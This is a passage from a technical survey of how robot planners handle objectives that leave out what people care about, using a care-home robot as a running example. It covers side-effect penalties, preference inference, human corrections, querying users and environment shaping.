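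The shape of the proxy matters more here than the small error in its weights. If the proxy used square roots and gave deliveries 10% too much weight, the planner would choose about 4.5 hours of deliveries and 3.7 hours each of cleaning and company, with a true value of 5.99. Cross and colleagues give a similar example, in which a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One possible proxy leads the agent to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

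The worst staffing plan, in which nobody does any work, is not on the frontier, so no tradeoff proxy leads to it. A tradeoff proxy can produce the worst feasible outcome only if there is a state that, compared with any other state, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. Cross and colleagues call this "possible, but not terribly natural". They prove only that harmful proxies exist and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

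Adding the missing features therefore does not by itself make a planner safe, though it lets an engineer correct how the objective values them. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which select from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best one.

### General penalties for side effects

Another approach is to penalise disturbance in general, so that nobody has to list every concern. In the symbolic setting, Klassen and colleagues describe three quantities that a planner can minimise while still achieving its goal:

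- the number of fluents the plan changes
- the number of other agents' possible goals it makes unreachable
- the number of goals that other agents can no longer reach by following particular policies

They convert each into a planning problem with costs, so that a planner which minimises cost will avoid the corresponding side effects.

The last two can give different results. Suppose the robot truck's oil blocks the raccoon's usual path to its den but leaves a longer way round. The raccoon can still reach its den, so the truck has not blocked its goal. But if the raccoon's policy is to follow its usual path, it will never get there.

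To protect the raccoon's goal, the model needs fluents for the oil and the raccoon's position, and it needs to specify how the raccoon can move, including that it can't cross oil. Someone also has to list the animals and their possible goals. Klassen and colleagues wrote their list by hand and suggest that future systems could learn such goals from data. The last two methods wouldn't protect a frog missing from the list, even if the model included a fluent for oil on its pond. Counting changed fluents doesn't require this list, but it still requires a fluent for the oil.

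For the care home, the engineer would have to add the residents as agents whose goal is to be asleep, and add a fluent to represent whether each resident is asleep. Even then, a planner that protects goals might take the corridor, because a woken resident can usually fall asleep again and so the goal remains reachable.

Reachability penalties apply a similar idea to the robot's own options. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes one called relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Suppose a model has four robot positions and a vase that is either intact or broken, making eight states. The robot can reach all eight while the vase is intact but only four after breaking it, so it incurs a penalty for breaking the vase.

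This method doesn't need a separate list of features, but it does need known dynamics and states that distinguish a broken vase from an intact one. If the model leaves out the vase, it has four states, all still reachable after the robot breaks the vase, so the penalty is zero. Even if the model included sleep, a version of the method that ignores how long it takes to reach a state wouldn't penalise waking a resident who later goes back to sleep.

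Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalise changes in an agent's ability to achieve randomly generated goals. They tested this in large environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Using only one randomly generated reward function, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects with modest extra computation. The method may therefore help protect concerns that designers forgot to mention. But a random goal defined over the care-home model can refer only to the robot's position, its battery and the parcel, so taking the corridor at night changes the robot's ability to achieve such goals no more than taking it at noon.

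### Inferring preferences from the initial state

Penalties on change also discourage changes that people want. Shah and colleagues propose that the robot learn which changes matter from the state of the world when it arrives. People have already been acting there, so that state is evidence of what they want. If a vase stands intact in a busy room, the people who use the room have probably been walking around it.

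Their algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·f(s), and that a person, Alice, usually chooses actions that serve her reward well. It then looks for the weights that make the observed state s₀ most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of the probabilities, given θ, of all past courses of action that end in s₀

The robot adds the inferred weights to the weights in its stated reward, with a parameter that controls the balance between them.

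Each trip that leaves the vase intact is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of her convenient routes cross the vase's position. If she didn't care about the vase, she would choose among these routes at random, and it would survive ten trips with probability 1/1,024. If she did care, it would certainly survive. After one trip, an intact vase is therefore twice as likely if she cares as if she doesn't, and after ten trips it is 1,024 times as likely.

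Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with two penalties in small grid environments. The table shows which methods behaved as desired when the stated reward left something out.

| Method | Avoid a nearby vase | Avoid a moving toy train | Collect apples | Keep the train powered | Avoid a distant vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Penalty for changed features | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
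| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inference from the initial state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the penalty for changed features, the robot immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving, because the train's location was one of the features. Keeping the train powered required giving it a battery, which both penalties treated as a side effect. The new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because a battery was missing and the train was working.

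The algorithm failed to protect the distant vase because none of Alice's sensible routes went near it. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it considered routes that crossed the vase, and it then avoided breaking the vase. Shah and colleagues also point out that the algorithm wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen isn't there as a result of human effort.

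The algorithm depends on a roughly correct estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, the initial state provides little evidence. If it is too long, the robot still tends to learn what to avoid, but it may conclude that someone who collected only two apples in all that time didn't want them much.

It also needs known dynamics and hand-coded features, including one for broken vases. Shah and colleagues describe these as unrealistic assumptions made to demonstrate the idea. Without the broken-vase feature, the algorithm can't distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, so the vase's survival can't affect the weights. In the original care-home model, the initial state is {at-storeroom, battery-charged, has-parcel}, whether the night staff have spent years walking quietly past the bedrooms or have never considered the residents.

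## Detecting an omission from human behaviour the model cannot explain

Inferring preferences from the state of a room assigns weights to features the robot already models. When no weighting of those features makes a person's choices look sensible, a feature may be missing. Suppose the night nurse starts choosing the care-home robot's routes herself, sending it along the corridor at noon and through the passage at 3 a.m. The original model doesn't include the time of day, so whichever route its weights favour, one of her choices looks like a mistake.

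### Measuring how well a model explains people

People also make ordinary mistakes, so a robot needs some way to allow for them. Researchers often use the noisily rational model, in which people usually but not always choose an option with a low cost:

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / (the sum of exp(−β C_θ(u′)) over all options u′)

Here u is what the person did, θ is a list of weights on the modelled features, and C_θ(u) is the cost of u under those weights. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they choose the lowest-cost option more reliably. If the corridor has a cost of 4 and the passage has a cost of 6, the person takes the corridor 50% of the time when β = 0, 88% when β = 1 and 98% when β = 2.

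Many earlier methods fixed β and inferred only the weights. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), both on robot arms, also estimate β and use it as a measure of confidence. A low β under every weighting suggests that the robot lacks the feature the person cares about. The papers took this idea from work on predicting pedestrians and applied it to learning what a robot's objective should be. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the papers fix the length of the weight vector θ at 1 to make values of β comparable.

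How low β falls depends on which choices the robot sees. The table shows three sets of trips that the nurse might route, where the routes differ in cost by 2.

| Trips | Corridor | Passage | Best explanation without a clock | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by day, 10 at night | 10 | 10 | She chooses at random | 0 |
| 15 by day, 5 at night | 15 | 5 | She prefers the corridor but slips one time in four | 0.55 |
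| 5 at night | 0 | 5 | She always prefers the passage | As high as the method allows |

The same feature is missing in every row, but only the first gives a clear warning.

### Corrections to a robot arm

The 2018 paper covers people who push a moving robot arm to correct it. In one example, a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also brings the arm closer to the table, so a standard learning method infers that she wants it nearer the table.

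To estimate β while the arm is moving, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push u with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed the modelled features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of a cup above the table. Someone pushes it down by 3 units and sideways by 1, so the squared length of the push is 9 + 1 = 10. A push straight down by 3 would have changed the height just as much, and its squared length is 9. With k = 2, the estimate is 1. If the person had pushed down by 3 and sideways by 4, the squared length would have been 25 and the estimate only 1/16. All that sideways effort suggests that the person wanted something other than a lower cup.

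The robot then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (change in the modelled features)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and p is roughly the probability that the robot's features explain the push. When β is high, p is close to 1 and the robot makes the standard update, but when β is low, p is close to 0 and the weights hardly change. The researchers worked out how β relates to p using pushes from people they had told what to correct.

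Those pushes came from 12 people, who each corrected a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. They adjusted its distance from the table or from themselves, or the angle of the cup. The researchers recalculated β with different features removed from the robot's model. The estimates were significantly higher when the model contained the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. The estimates also varied widely among pushes the model could explain, because some people pushed more efficiently than others.

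Another 12 people tested the learning method. The arm carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and its model either included the relevant feature or left it out. When the feature was missing, the new method brought the arm's movements significantly closer to the desired ones than the standard method did (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the arm as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

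The method can prevent a robot from learning the wrong lesson from a correction, but it doesn't teach the right one, because a low β doesn't show which feature is missing. The 2020 paper suggests that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, or in some settings ignore the correction. Ignoring a correction could be worse than misunderstanding it. If the nurse pushes the care-home robot away from the corridor at 3 a.m. and the robot ignores her, it wakes the residents, whereas a robot that wrongly concluded she never wanted it in the corridor would stay out and let them sleep.

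### False alarms and missed omissions

Bobu and colleagues also tested the approach on full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm from a cupboard to a table. The robot's model had three features: movement efficiency, distance from the table, and distance from a laptop.

| What people demonstrated | In the model? | Confidence from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
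| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High for 10 of 12 | Correct feature, fairly high confidence |
| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low | Low confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | High for those that also avoided the laptop, low for others | Low confidence, leaning towards the laptop |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | Unclear | Correct feature, reasonably high confidence |

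The third row shows how a missing feature can go unnoticed. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot was confident that the laptop was what mattered. The same could happen in the care home if the robot's battery usually ran low by evening. The nurse's choices would then fit the rule "take the passage when the battery is low", and β would be high. The robot would behave well until someone charged it in the evening, when the rule would no longer lead it to take the passage.

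The last row shows a false alarm. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table at every point along the path, so the ideal movement was to drop straight down to just above the table and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural. Their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, because its model of how people would demonstrate it was wrong.

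More demonstrations helped in both cases. But Bobu and colleagues describe a more fundamental limitation: a robot can often explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong features and attribute the rest to noise. This becomes more likely as the robot's range of possible objectives grows. Adding features therefore makes an important omission less likely, but it can also make any remaining omission harder to detect. The experiments used only a few features, so they don't show how serious this problem would be in a large model.

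The method also needs somebody to object. If the robot goes past the bedrooms while the nurse is on another floor, the nurse can't correct it, and a sleepy resident is unlikely to get up and push it.

### When the person left something out

Behaviour can also fail to fit the model because the person overlooked something. According to the theory of construals described earlier, people plan with only a few of a task's causes and effects. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer from someone's actions what they probably ignored.

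In their version of the theory, a construal C is the set of objects that a person considers. The probability of choosing it depends on its usefulness for planning, its complexity, and habits λ that make the person more or less likely to notice each kind of object. Given a record of someone's actions, the method looks for the habits that maximise

the sum, over all construals C, of P(actions | C) × P(C | λ)

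One test uses a simple driving game. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100. A car on ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. In one scene with two patches of ice, a driver who considers everything avoids both. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch, while one with a strong tendency crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

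An observer who assumed that drivers notice everything might conclude that these drivers like ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 simulated drives in another scene, where adjusting the rewards couldn't reproduce the effect of not noticing something. They gave a standard reward-inference method all the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The original driver had used two patches about equally often, but the best-fitting imitation mostly used one of them, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

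The new method recovered the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers fairly well for ice and cones, but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that even drivers with a habit of ignoring parked cars consider them, so the habit has little effect on behaviour. The researchers also simulated 215 drivers in ten scenes based on real traffic. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate each driver's habits.

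All the drivers were simulated, and the method was given the true rewards and a list of possible habits. It can't yet tell from a real person's behaviour whether they overlooked something or didn't care about it. This matters for any robot that learns from people. A temporary nurse in a hurry might send the care-home robot down the corridor at night without thinking of the residents' sleep. A robot that learned from her might then give their sleep no weight, even if its model included it.

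### Features that demonstrations leave unclear

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to separate neglect from indifference by asking. They replace the single β with one for each feature:

P(τ) is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here τ is a demonstration, φᵢ(τ) is its value on feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ has no effect on the probability, so the demonstrations contain no information about θᵢ, and the feature is underspecified even though it is in the model.

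The robot looks for such features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. Suppose a nurse guides the care-home robot along the corridor four times, at 0.3, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.9 metres from the bedroom doors. The variance is about 0.49, but whether that is high depends on the corridor's width. In a very narrow corridor, the distances would be similar even if she paid no attention to the doors.

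The researchers therefore build reference distributions by simulating demonstrations for every combination of features that a person might attend to or ignore, and recording each feature's variance in both conditions. If simulated nurses typically produce a variance near 0.05 when they attend to the doors and near 0.5 when they ignore them, a real nurse whose variance is close to 0.5 probably wasn't attending to the doors. The robot compares all possible sets of neglected features in this way and selects the most probable one. When the list also contains irrelevant objects, a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.

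The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance from a laptop, and requests more demonstrations that take that feature into account. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

In simulations of an arm carrying coffee, this method generally recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. A study with 12 people and a real arm compared three ways for the robot to request more demonstrations: giving no guidance, showing the movement it currently rated best, or naming the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured the change in reward as a fraction of the reward's range across the test movements.

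| Request | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Showing its current best movement | −0.016 |
| Naming the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that helped, but the improvement was small and depended on how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what the person was attending to. People who only watched the robot move often misidentified what it needed to learn, though five participants preferred this approach and five preferred the explanation. Explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' workload.

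### Targeted choices between two movements

Someone who found a feature hard to control the first time may not do much better when asked to control it. An October 2026 follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu), has the robot show two movements and ask which one the person prefers.

The robot uses the demonstrations to form a probability distribution over the feature weights. It keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about underspecified ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare the two movements that should reduce its uncertainty most. Since nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the underspecified features, the pairs tend to differ on those. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

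Merker and colleagues compared this with a standard method that uses the demonstrations without correcting for neglected features. Across 20 simulated configurations, the reward with the correction was an average of 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the neglected features were a utensil's distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

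In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But in simulations with one neglected feature, focusing every answer on that feature eventually reduced the reward, because the answers showed that the person cared about the feature but not how to balance it against everything else. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

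In both studies with people, the researchers told the robot which features were underspecified, so neither study tested whether it could identify them from real demonstrations. In the October method, an incorrect diagnosis can make the robot discard useful information about a feature that people had demonstrated well.

Both methods also start from a list of candidate features. They can reveal that a listed feature needs more attention, but they can't find one that isn't on the list, such as residents-asleep in the original care-home model. The robot might notice that the nurse's routes vary in how close they come to the bedrooms, and tell her it is uncertain about that distance. She would then demonstrate the passage at night and the corridor by day, so the distance would vary as much as before. Variation that persists after a direct question might indicate a missing feature, but neither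 paper tests this.

### Overrides of planning software

Workers who depart from a program's instructions provide similar evidence outside the laboratory. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies packers in Alibaba's warehouses, where a program specifies which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Such algorithms mainly optimise the use of space in each box. The packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Dinalog slides summarising the research, roughly three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box.

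Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of departures from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes workers have information that the algorithm lacks and find a better solution. At other times, they don't want to follow a complicated instruction. Only the first kind of departure shows that the algorithm lacks a fact about the package, but the second can also point to an omission, since an objective that counts only box space leaves out the effort of packing. Overall, the departures increased packing time, so a departure doesn't prove that the worker had a better plan.

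Sun and colleagues then designed an algorithm that anticipates these departures and allows for them in its instructions. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among packages where they expected workers to deviate, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

An algorithm can predict overrides without representing the reasons for them. For example, it might learn that packers choose larger boxes for certain toys even if it has no feature for stiffness. But without a clock, a program in the care home could learn only how often the nurse overrides it, not when.

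Other overrides may be due more to the person than to a gap in the model. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who delayed orders when the software recommended them and rushed to order when it didn't. The study attributes these overrides to behavioural biases. Adding features to the software to match every override would build those biases into its plans.

Human judgment can also contain information that an algorithm lacks even when nobody overrides the algorithm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the on-time completion rate by 5 percentage points. The managers may have known something about the cases or analysts that the algorithm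 didn't take into account, but this result alone doesn't show what it was.

An engineer can narrow the possibilities by comparing overrides with information outside the planning model. The care-home robot probably logs the time of every trip, even though its planner has no clock. Sorting the nurse's overrides by time would show that they all happened at night. The engineer would still not know whether she was protecting the residents' sleep or keeping the corridor clear for the night medicine trolley.

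## Asking people about plans and their effects

The engineer could ask the nurse why she sends the robot through the passage at night, but somebody would then have to turn her answer into a change to the model. Researchers have mostly built systems that ask narrower questions, whose answers a planner can use directly. What these systems can learn depends on whether they show a person a feature, a complete plan or the robot at work.

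### Permission to change a feature

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the most cautious of these systems, which sorts features into three groups. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked unless it asks the user and is told it may change them.

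Suppose the care-home robot has to take a tray from the kitchen to the day room. Three features are unknown: whether the lounge rug is clean, whether a glass door is closed, and whether the linen trolley is in its place.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lounge and through the glass door | Rug, door | 3 |
| Across the lounge and around the door | Rug | 5 |
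| Through the laundry | Trolley | 6 |
| Past the bedrooms | None | 9 |

If the robot asks nothing, it has to go past the bedrooms. The algorithm finds out which questions might help by planning the trip with different features locked.

1. With nothing locked, the best route takes 3 minutes and changes the rug and the door, so both are relevant.
2. With the rug locked, the best route goes through the laundry, so the trolley is relevant too.
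3. With the door locked, the best route takes 5 minutes and changes only the rug.
4. With the rug and the trolley locked, only the route past the bedrooms remains.

The other four combinations need no new planning. Locking only the trolley, for example, doesn't affect the 3-minute route. The algorithm also ignores any feature that the best plan would never change, such as the position of a box in a far corner, so the robot doesn't ask the user about it.

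The robot may still have more relevant features than the user has patience for. Suppose it can ask a single question about k features. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best permitted plan after it asks about the features in Q, if the user would allow changes to those in C. Then

regret of Q = the maximum of u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) over all questions Q′ about k features and all sets C

The robot asks the question with the smallest regret. With k = 2, the possible questions compare as follows.

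| Question | Worst case | Minutes after this question | Minutes after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and trolley | User allows rug and door only | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Rug and door | User allows trolley only | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Door and trolley | User allows rug and door only | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The robot does better to ask about the rug and the trolley than about the rug and the door. The fastest route changes both the rug and the door, but if the user protects the rug, a robot that asked about those two is left with the 9-minute route. A simpler, greedy method can choose the worse question. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in 1,500 simulated 6 × 6 grids, each with ten carpets that the robot might dirty. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search. The greedy method fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets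 and all ten were relevant.

The user can base her answers on facts that aren't in the model. In one of the paper's examples, the user knows which boxes hold fragile objects, but the robot doesn't. She can still protect the contents by refusing to let the robot move those boxes, because the model includes the boxes' positions.

The residents' sleep has no such protection. The guarantee that the robot changes nothing without permission assumes a complete model and covers only the features in it. Since residents-asleep isn't in the model, the robot counts the route past the bedrooms as safe. If the model included it as an unknown feature, the robot would treat it as locked, and at night it would have no safe route until it asked. The robot protects every feature in the model by default, but leaving a feature out has the same effect as marking it free. A manager who refuses permission for the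 rug, the door and the trolley because she thinks "no" is the cautious answer could make matters worse by sending the robot past the bedrooms.

### A choice of complete plans

The manager would probably notice the problem if the robot showed her its routes on a map. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, have the planner produce a small set of different plans and let the user pick one. In the simplest version, the planner has no information about what she wants. It looks for k plans that are all at least a distance d apart, where one measure of distance is

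distance = 1 − (number of actions that both plans contain) / (number of actions that at least one contains)

The two original care-home routes have no actions in common, so their distance is 1, the maximum. A planner that looked for two very different plans would offer both, and at 3 a.m. the manager could choose the passage without having to explain her choice or know what the model contains. Merker and colleagues also let people choose between paired movements, but their aim was to learn the weights of listed features.

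This works only if the plans differ in something the manager cares about. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a user is less likely to like two plans equally if they differ in their actions, states or causal structure. To show why offering plans she likes unequally would help, they give an example of five plans, of which the user likes two best, two less and one least. The chance that a pair of plans includes a favourite is one half if she likes the two equally and three quarters if she doesn't.

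But two plans may differ greatly in modelled terms and not at all in the omitted quantity, or the reverse. Suppose a plan for the night round has ten actions, and a quieter version adds one more, closing a door before the robot sets off. The two plans share ten of eleven actions, so their distance is about 0.09. A planner that requires a distance of at least 0.5 can never offer both. In the forestry example, nine cuts in one block and nine scattered cuts have the same acreages, so a planner using FORPLAN's variables would treat them as a single plan. No care-home plan can include waiting until morning, because the model has no action for it.

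Giving the planner some information about the user's preferences can make this worse. In their other version, Nguyen and colleagues suppose that she cares about time and cost but hasn't specified the trade-off. The value to minimise is

w × time + (1 − w) × cost

where the planner knows only how likely each weight w is. They give an example with seven plans, only three of which are best for any w. Those three are enough for a user who cares about nothing else. One of the plans they leave out takes 11 units of time and costs 14, while another takes 10 and costs 12. If the slower, dearer plan were the only quiet one, the user would never see it. The care-home passage would disappear in the same way, because it takes longer than the corridor and the model records nothing in its favour. The manager is therefore more likely to see the quiet route if nobody has told the planner that she likes speed.

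### Learning a penalty from feedback

Some harms are hard to recognise on a map. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, let people respond to a robot's actions instead. From these responses, the robot learns a penalty for harm, separate from the reward for its task, and uses a statistical model to extend the penalty to situations nobody has commented on. It then replans to minimise the penalty while keeping the loss on its task within a limit called the slack.

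When the harmful actions are known, an algorithm can calculate how much slack the robot needs to avoid them all:

slack = | best task value − best task value with every harmful action disabled |

In the care home at night, the best route takes 4 minutes, or 6 if the corridor is disabled, so the slack is 2 minutes. If the passage were closed, no finite slack would be enough, and the manager would have to decide how much delay she could accept to reduce the harm. The researchers intend the method for harms that are undesirable but not critical to safety, because it prioritizes completing the task over avoiding harm.

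They tested it in simulation on two tasks. In one, a robot pushed a box across a room and could dirty a rug. In the other, a car could splash water by driving fast through puddles, and a splash counted as severe if pedestrians were nearby and mild otherwise. The table shows how the kinds of feedback compared when the harm was avoidable.

| Feedback | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Says how bad a randomly chosen action is | Much less harm after 500 answers |
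| Strict approval | Rejects any harmful action | Much less harm after 500 answers |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely harmful actions | Less effective, since the robot learned nothing about mild harm |
| Corrections | Watches the robot and replaces bad actions | Needed the fewest answers |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task acceptably | Better than no feedback, but more demonstrations didn't always help |

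Corrections and demonstrations can also lead the robot to rule out acceptable actions. When someone corrects an action, the robot treats every other action in that situation as unacceptable. Strict approval didn't let the box-pushing robot distinguish severe harms from mild ones, so when it couldn't avoid the rug altogether, it had no basis for choosing between them.

### Feedback about a feature the robot lacks

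These results all depend on the robot having features that predict the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiments without them. The box-pushing robot no longer had a feature for the type of floor, and learned only from whether it was pushing the box. The car had no features for puddles or pedestrians, and learned only from its speed. The same action could now receive conflicting feedback, and learning got worse in both tasks. The test may be slightly harsh for the rug, because the rug stays in one place and a robot that also learned from its position could have avoided that part of the floor. Position wouldn't help much with pedestrians, who move.

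The nurse's feedback would conflict in the same way. Without a clock, the robot can learn only an average penalty for the corridor, as it did from the button that penalised it for waking residents. The size of that average doesn't affect its route here, because the robot reduces the penalty as far as the slack allows. It takes the passage day and night if it has 2 minutes to spare, and the corridor day and night if it doesn't. More feedback would only make the average more accurate. The conflict between her answers is good evidence that a feature is missing, but this method discards that evidence by averaging the answers.

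The robot may also be unable to spend its 2 minutes. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, found that the method divides the slack among individual decisions, each of which can lose only

(1 − γ) × slack

With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a slack of 2 minutes, the limit is 0.1 minutes per decision. Choosing the passage uses nearly all of the 2 minutes in one decision, so the robot would still take the corridor. Srivastava and colleagues instead apply the limit to the whole trip. In one of their tests, a robot could protect a rug by wrapping the box, which used exactly the full slack of 5. Their robot wrapped the box, but the earlier method couldn't, even with a perfect model of the harm. The earlier method had reduced harm in its own experiments, so the effect of dividing the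 slack probably depends on the task.

The newer method can also learn about harms that build up over a trip, such as driving fast through puddles for more than a quarter of the route. People label how harmful complete trips were, and an algorithm learns a small machine that keeps track of the relevant history. With 75 labelled trips for box-pushing and 300 for driving, its predictions were about 90% accurate. This automates the kind of memory that the care home needed to limit the robot to one corridor trip a night. But the researchers had to supply the function that detects the machine's inputs, which are facts such as "puddle with pedestrians nearby". The algorithm can learn what to remember about these facts but can't add new ones.

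In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) try to learn more from each answer. Their robot groups similar states and asks more questions about groups where its predictions have been wrong. It also chooses the form of each question by weighing what it expects to learn against the effort required and the chance of getting a reply. It might ask for a quick approval in one place and a detailed correction in another. In four simulated domains, this reduced how much feedback the robot needed. But the groups are based on the robot's own features, so the care-home robot would put noon and 3 a.m. in the same group however carefully it chose its questions.

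### Changing the building instead of the model

The manager may find it easier to change the corridor than the robot. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, propose a procedure for this. The robot plans as usual and shows a person some sample trips. She estimates the harm they would cause and chooses the change to the surroundings with the highest value:

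value of a change = reduction in harm − cost of the change

The robot then makes a new plan for the altered surroundings. If the change delays the robot too much or fails to reduce the harm, the procedure discards it and tries another.

In the earlier care-home example, a closed door blocked the noise, and one of the 5 night trips passed an open door. The manager could fit the bedroom doors with automatic closers. Suppose each waking counts as 10 points of harm and the price of the closers is equivalent to 3,000 points. If the closers prevent one waking a night, the harm they prevent will match their price after 300 nights. The robot can keep using the corridor at all hours, which saves the 2 minutes a day lost under the best conservative rule, and its model still has no feature for doors or sleep.

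The omission is even useful here. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that if a change affects only features the robot doesn't use in planning, the robot's plan stays the same. The manager can therefore fit the closers without making the robot's route worse.

In the box-pushing simulation, the possible changes included covering the rug and moving a vase. After at most five sample trips, the procedure found a change that prevented the harm without altering the robot's plan. Learning from approval was less effective, because the robot had no features for the rug or the vase. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' driving simulation, a car drove fast over potholes. The procedure eliminated the harm after ten sample trips if it considered every available change, but not if it could try only four.

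People also seem willing to make such changes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people about a household robot and a self-driving car, with 180 valid responses for each. About 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for the robot, and 92.5% said they would install a pothole sensor in the car. Among those willing, just over 60% in each group said they would pay for the item ($10 for the sheet, $50 for the sensor). People may not do what they say in a survey, but the prices are low enough to make these answers believable.

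Environment shaping requires someone who can predict how the robot will behave after a change and who has the authority to make that change. A change that suits one robot may also obstruct another or interfere with a different task. The closers would help with parcels, but a robot that collects laundry from the bedrooms might then be unable to open the doors.

### Effort and timing

The methods make very different demands on people.

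| Method | Work for the person | Does harm have to happen first? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for features | Answers a question about a few features | No |
| Choice of plans | Compares several plans for each trip | No |
| Approval | Judges hundreds of separate actions | No, if she can judge an action from a description |
| Corrections | Watches the robot constantly | No, if she steps in quickly enough |
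| Labelled trips | Judges dozens or hundreds of complete trips | Yes, unless the trips are simulated |
| Environment shaping | Studies sample trips and alters the building | No, if she can foresee the harm from the samples |

At 20 trips a day, the manager would have to choose a plan 7,300 times a year. She would like to choose once for the day and once for the night, but the robot can't store that instruction without a clock. Adding a clock would save far more work than presenting the plans better.

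When people are asked matters less for a dirty rug than for a frightened resident, but either harm can be prevented the first time only if somebody foresees it. Someone who had never thought about wheel noise would approve the corridor whether she was shown a description, a map or a sample trip. She might learn of the problem only when a resident complained, and in that case a method that accepts feedback afterwards would be the most useful.

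### When the person asked is not the person affected

Descriptions of most of these methods refer simply to "the user", as if the person who answers also bears the consequences. In the driving example, the user is in the car and the water splashes somebody else. Srivastava and colleagues let the user specify how often each kind of harm may occur, and suggest that a user might tolerate an occasional splash but not frequent ones. A pedestrian might set the limit at zero, but the method takes no input from pedestrians.

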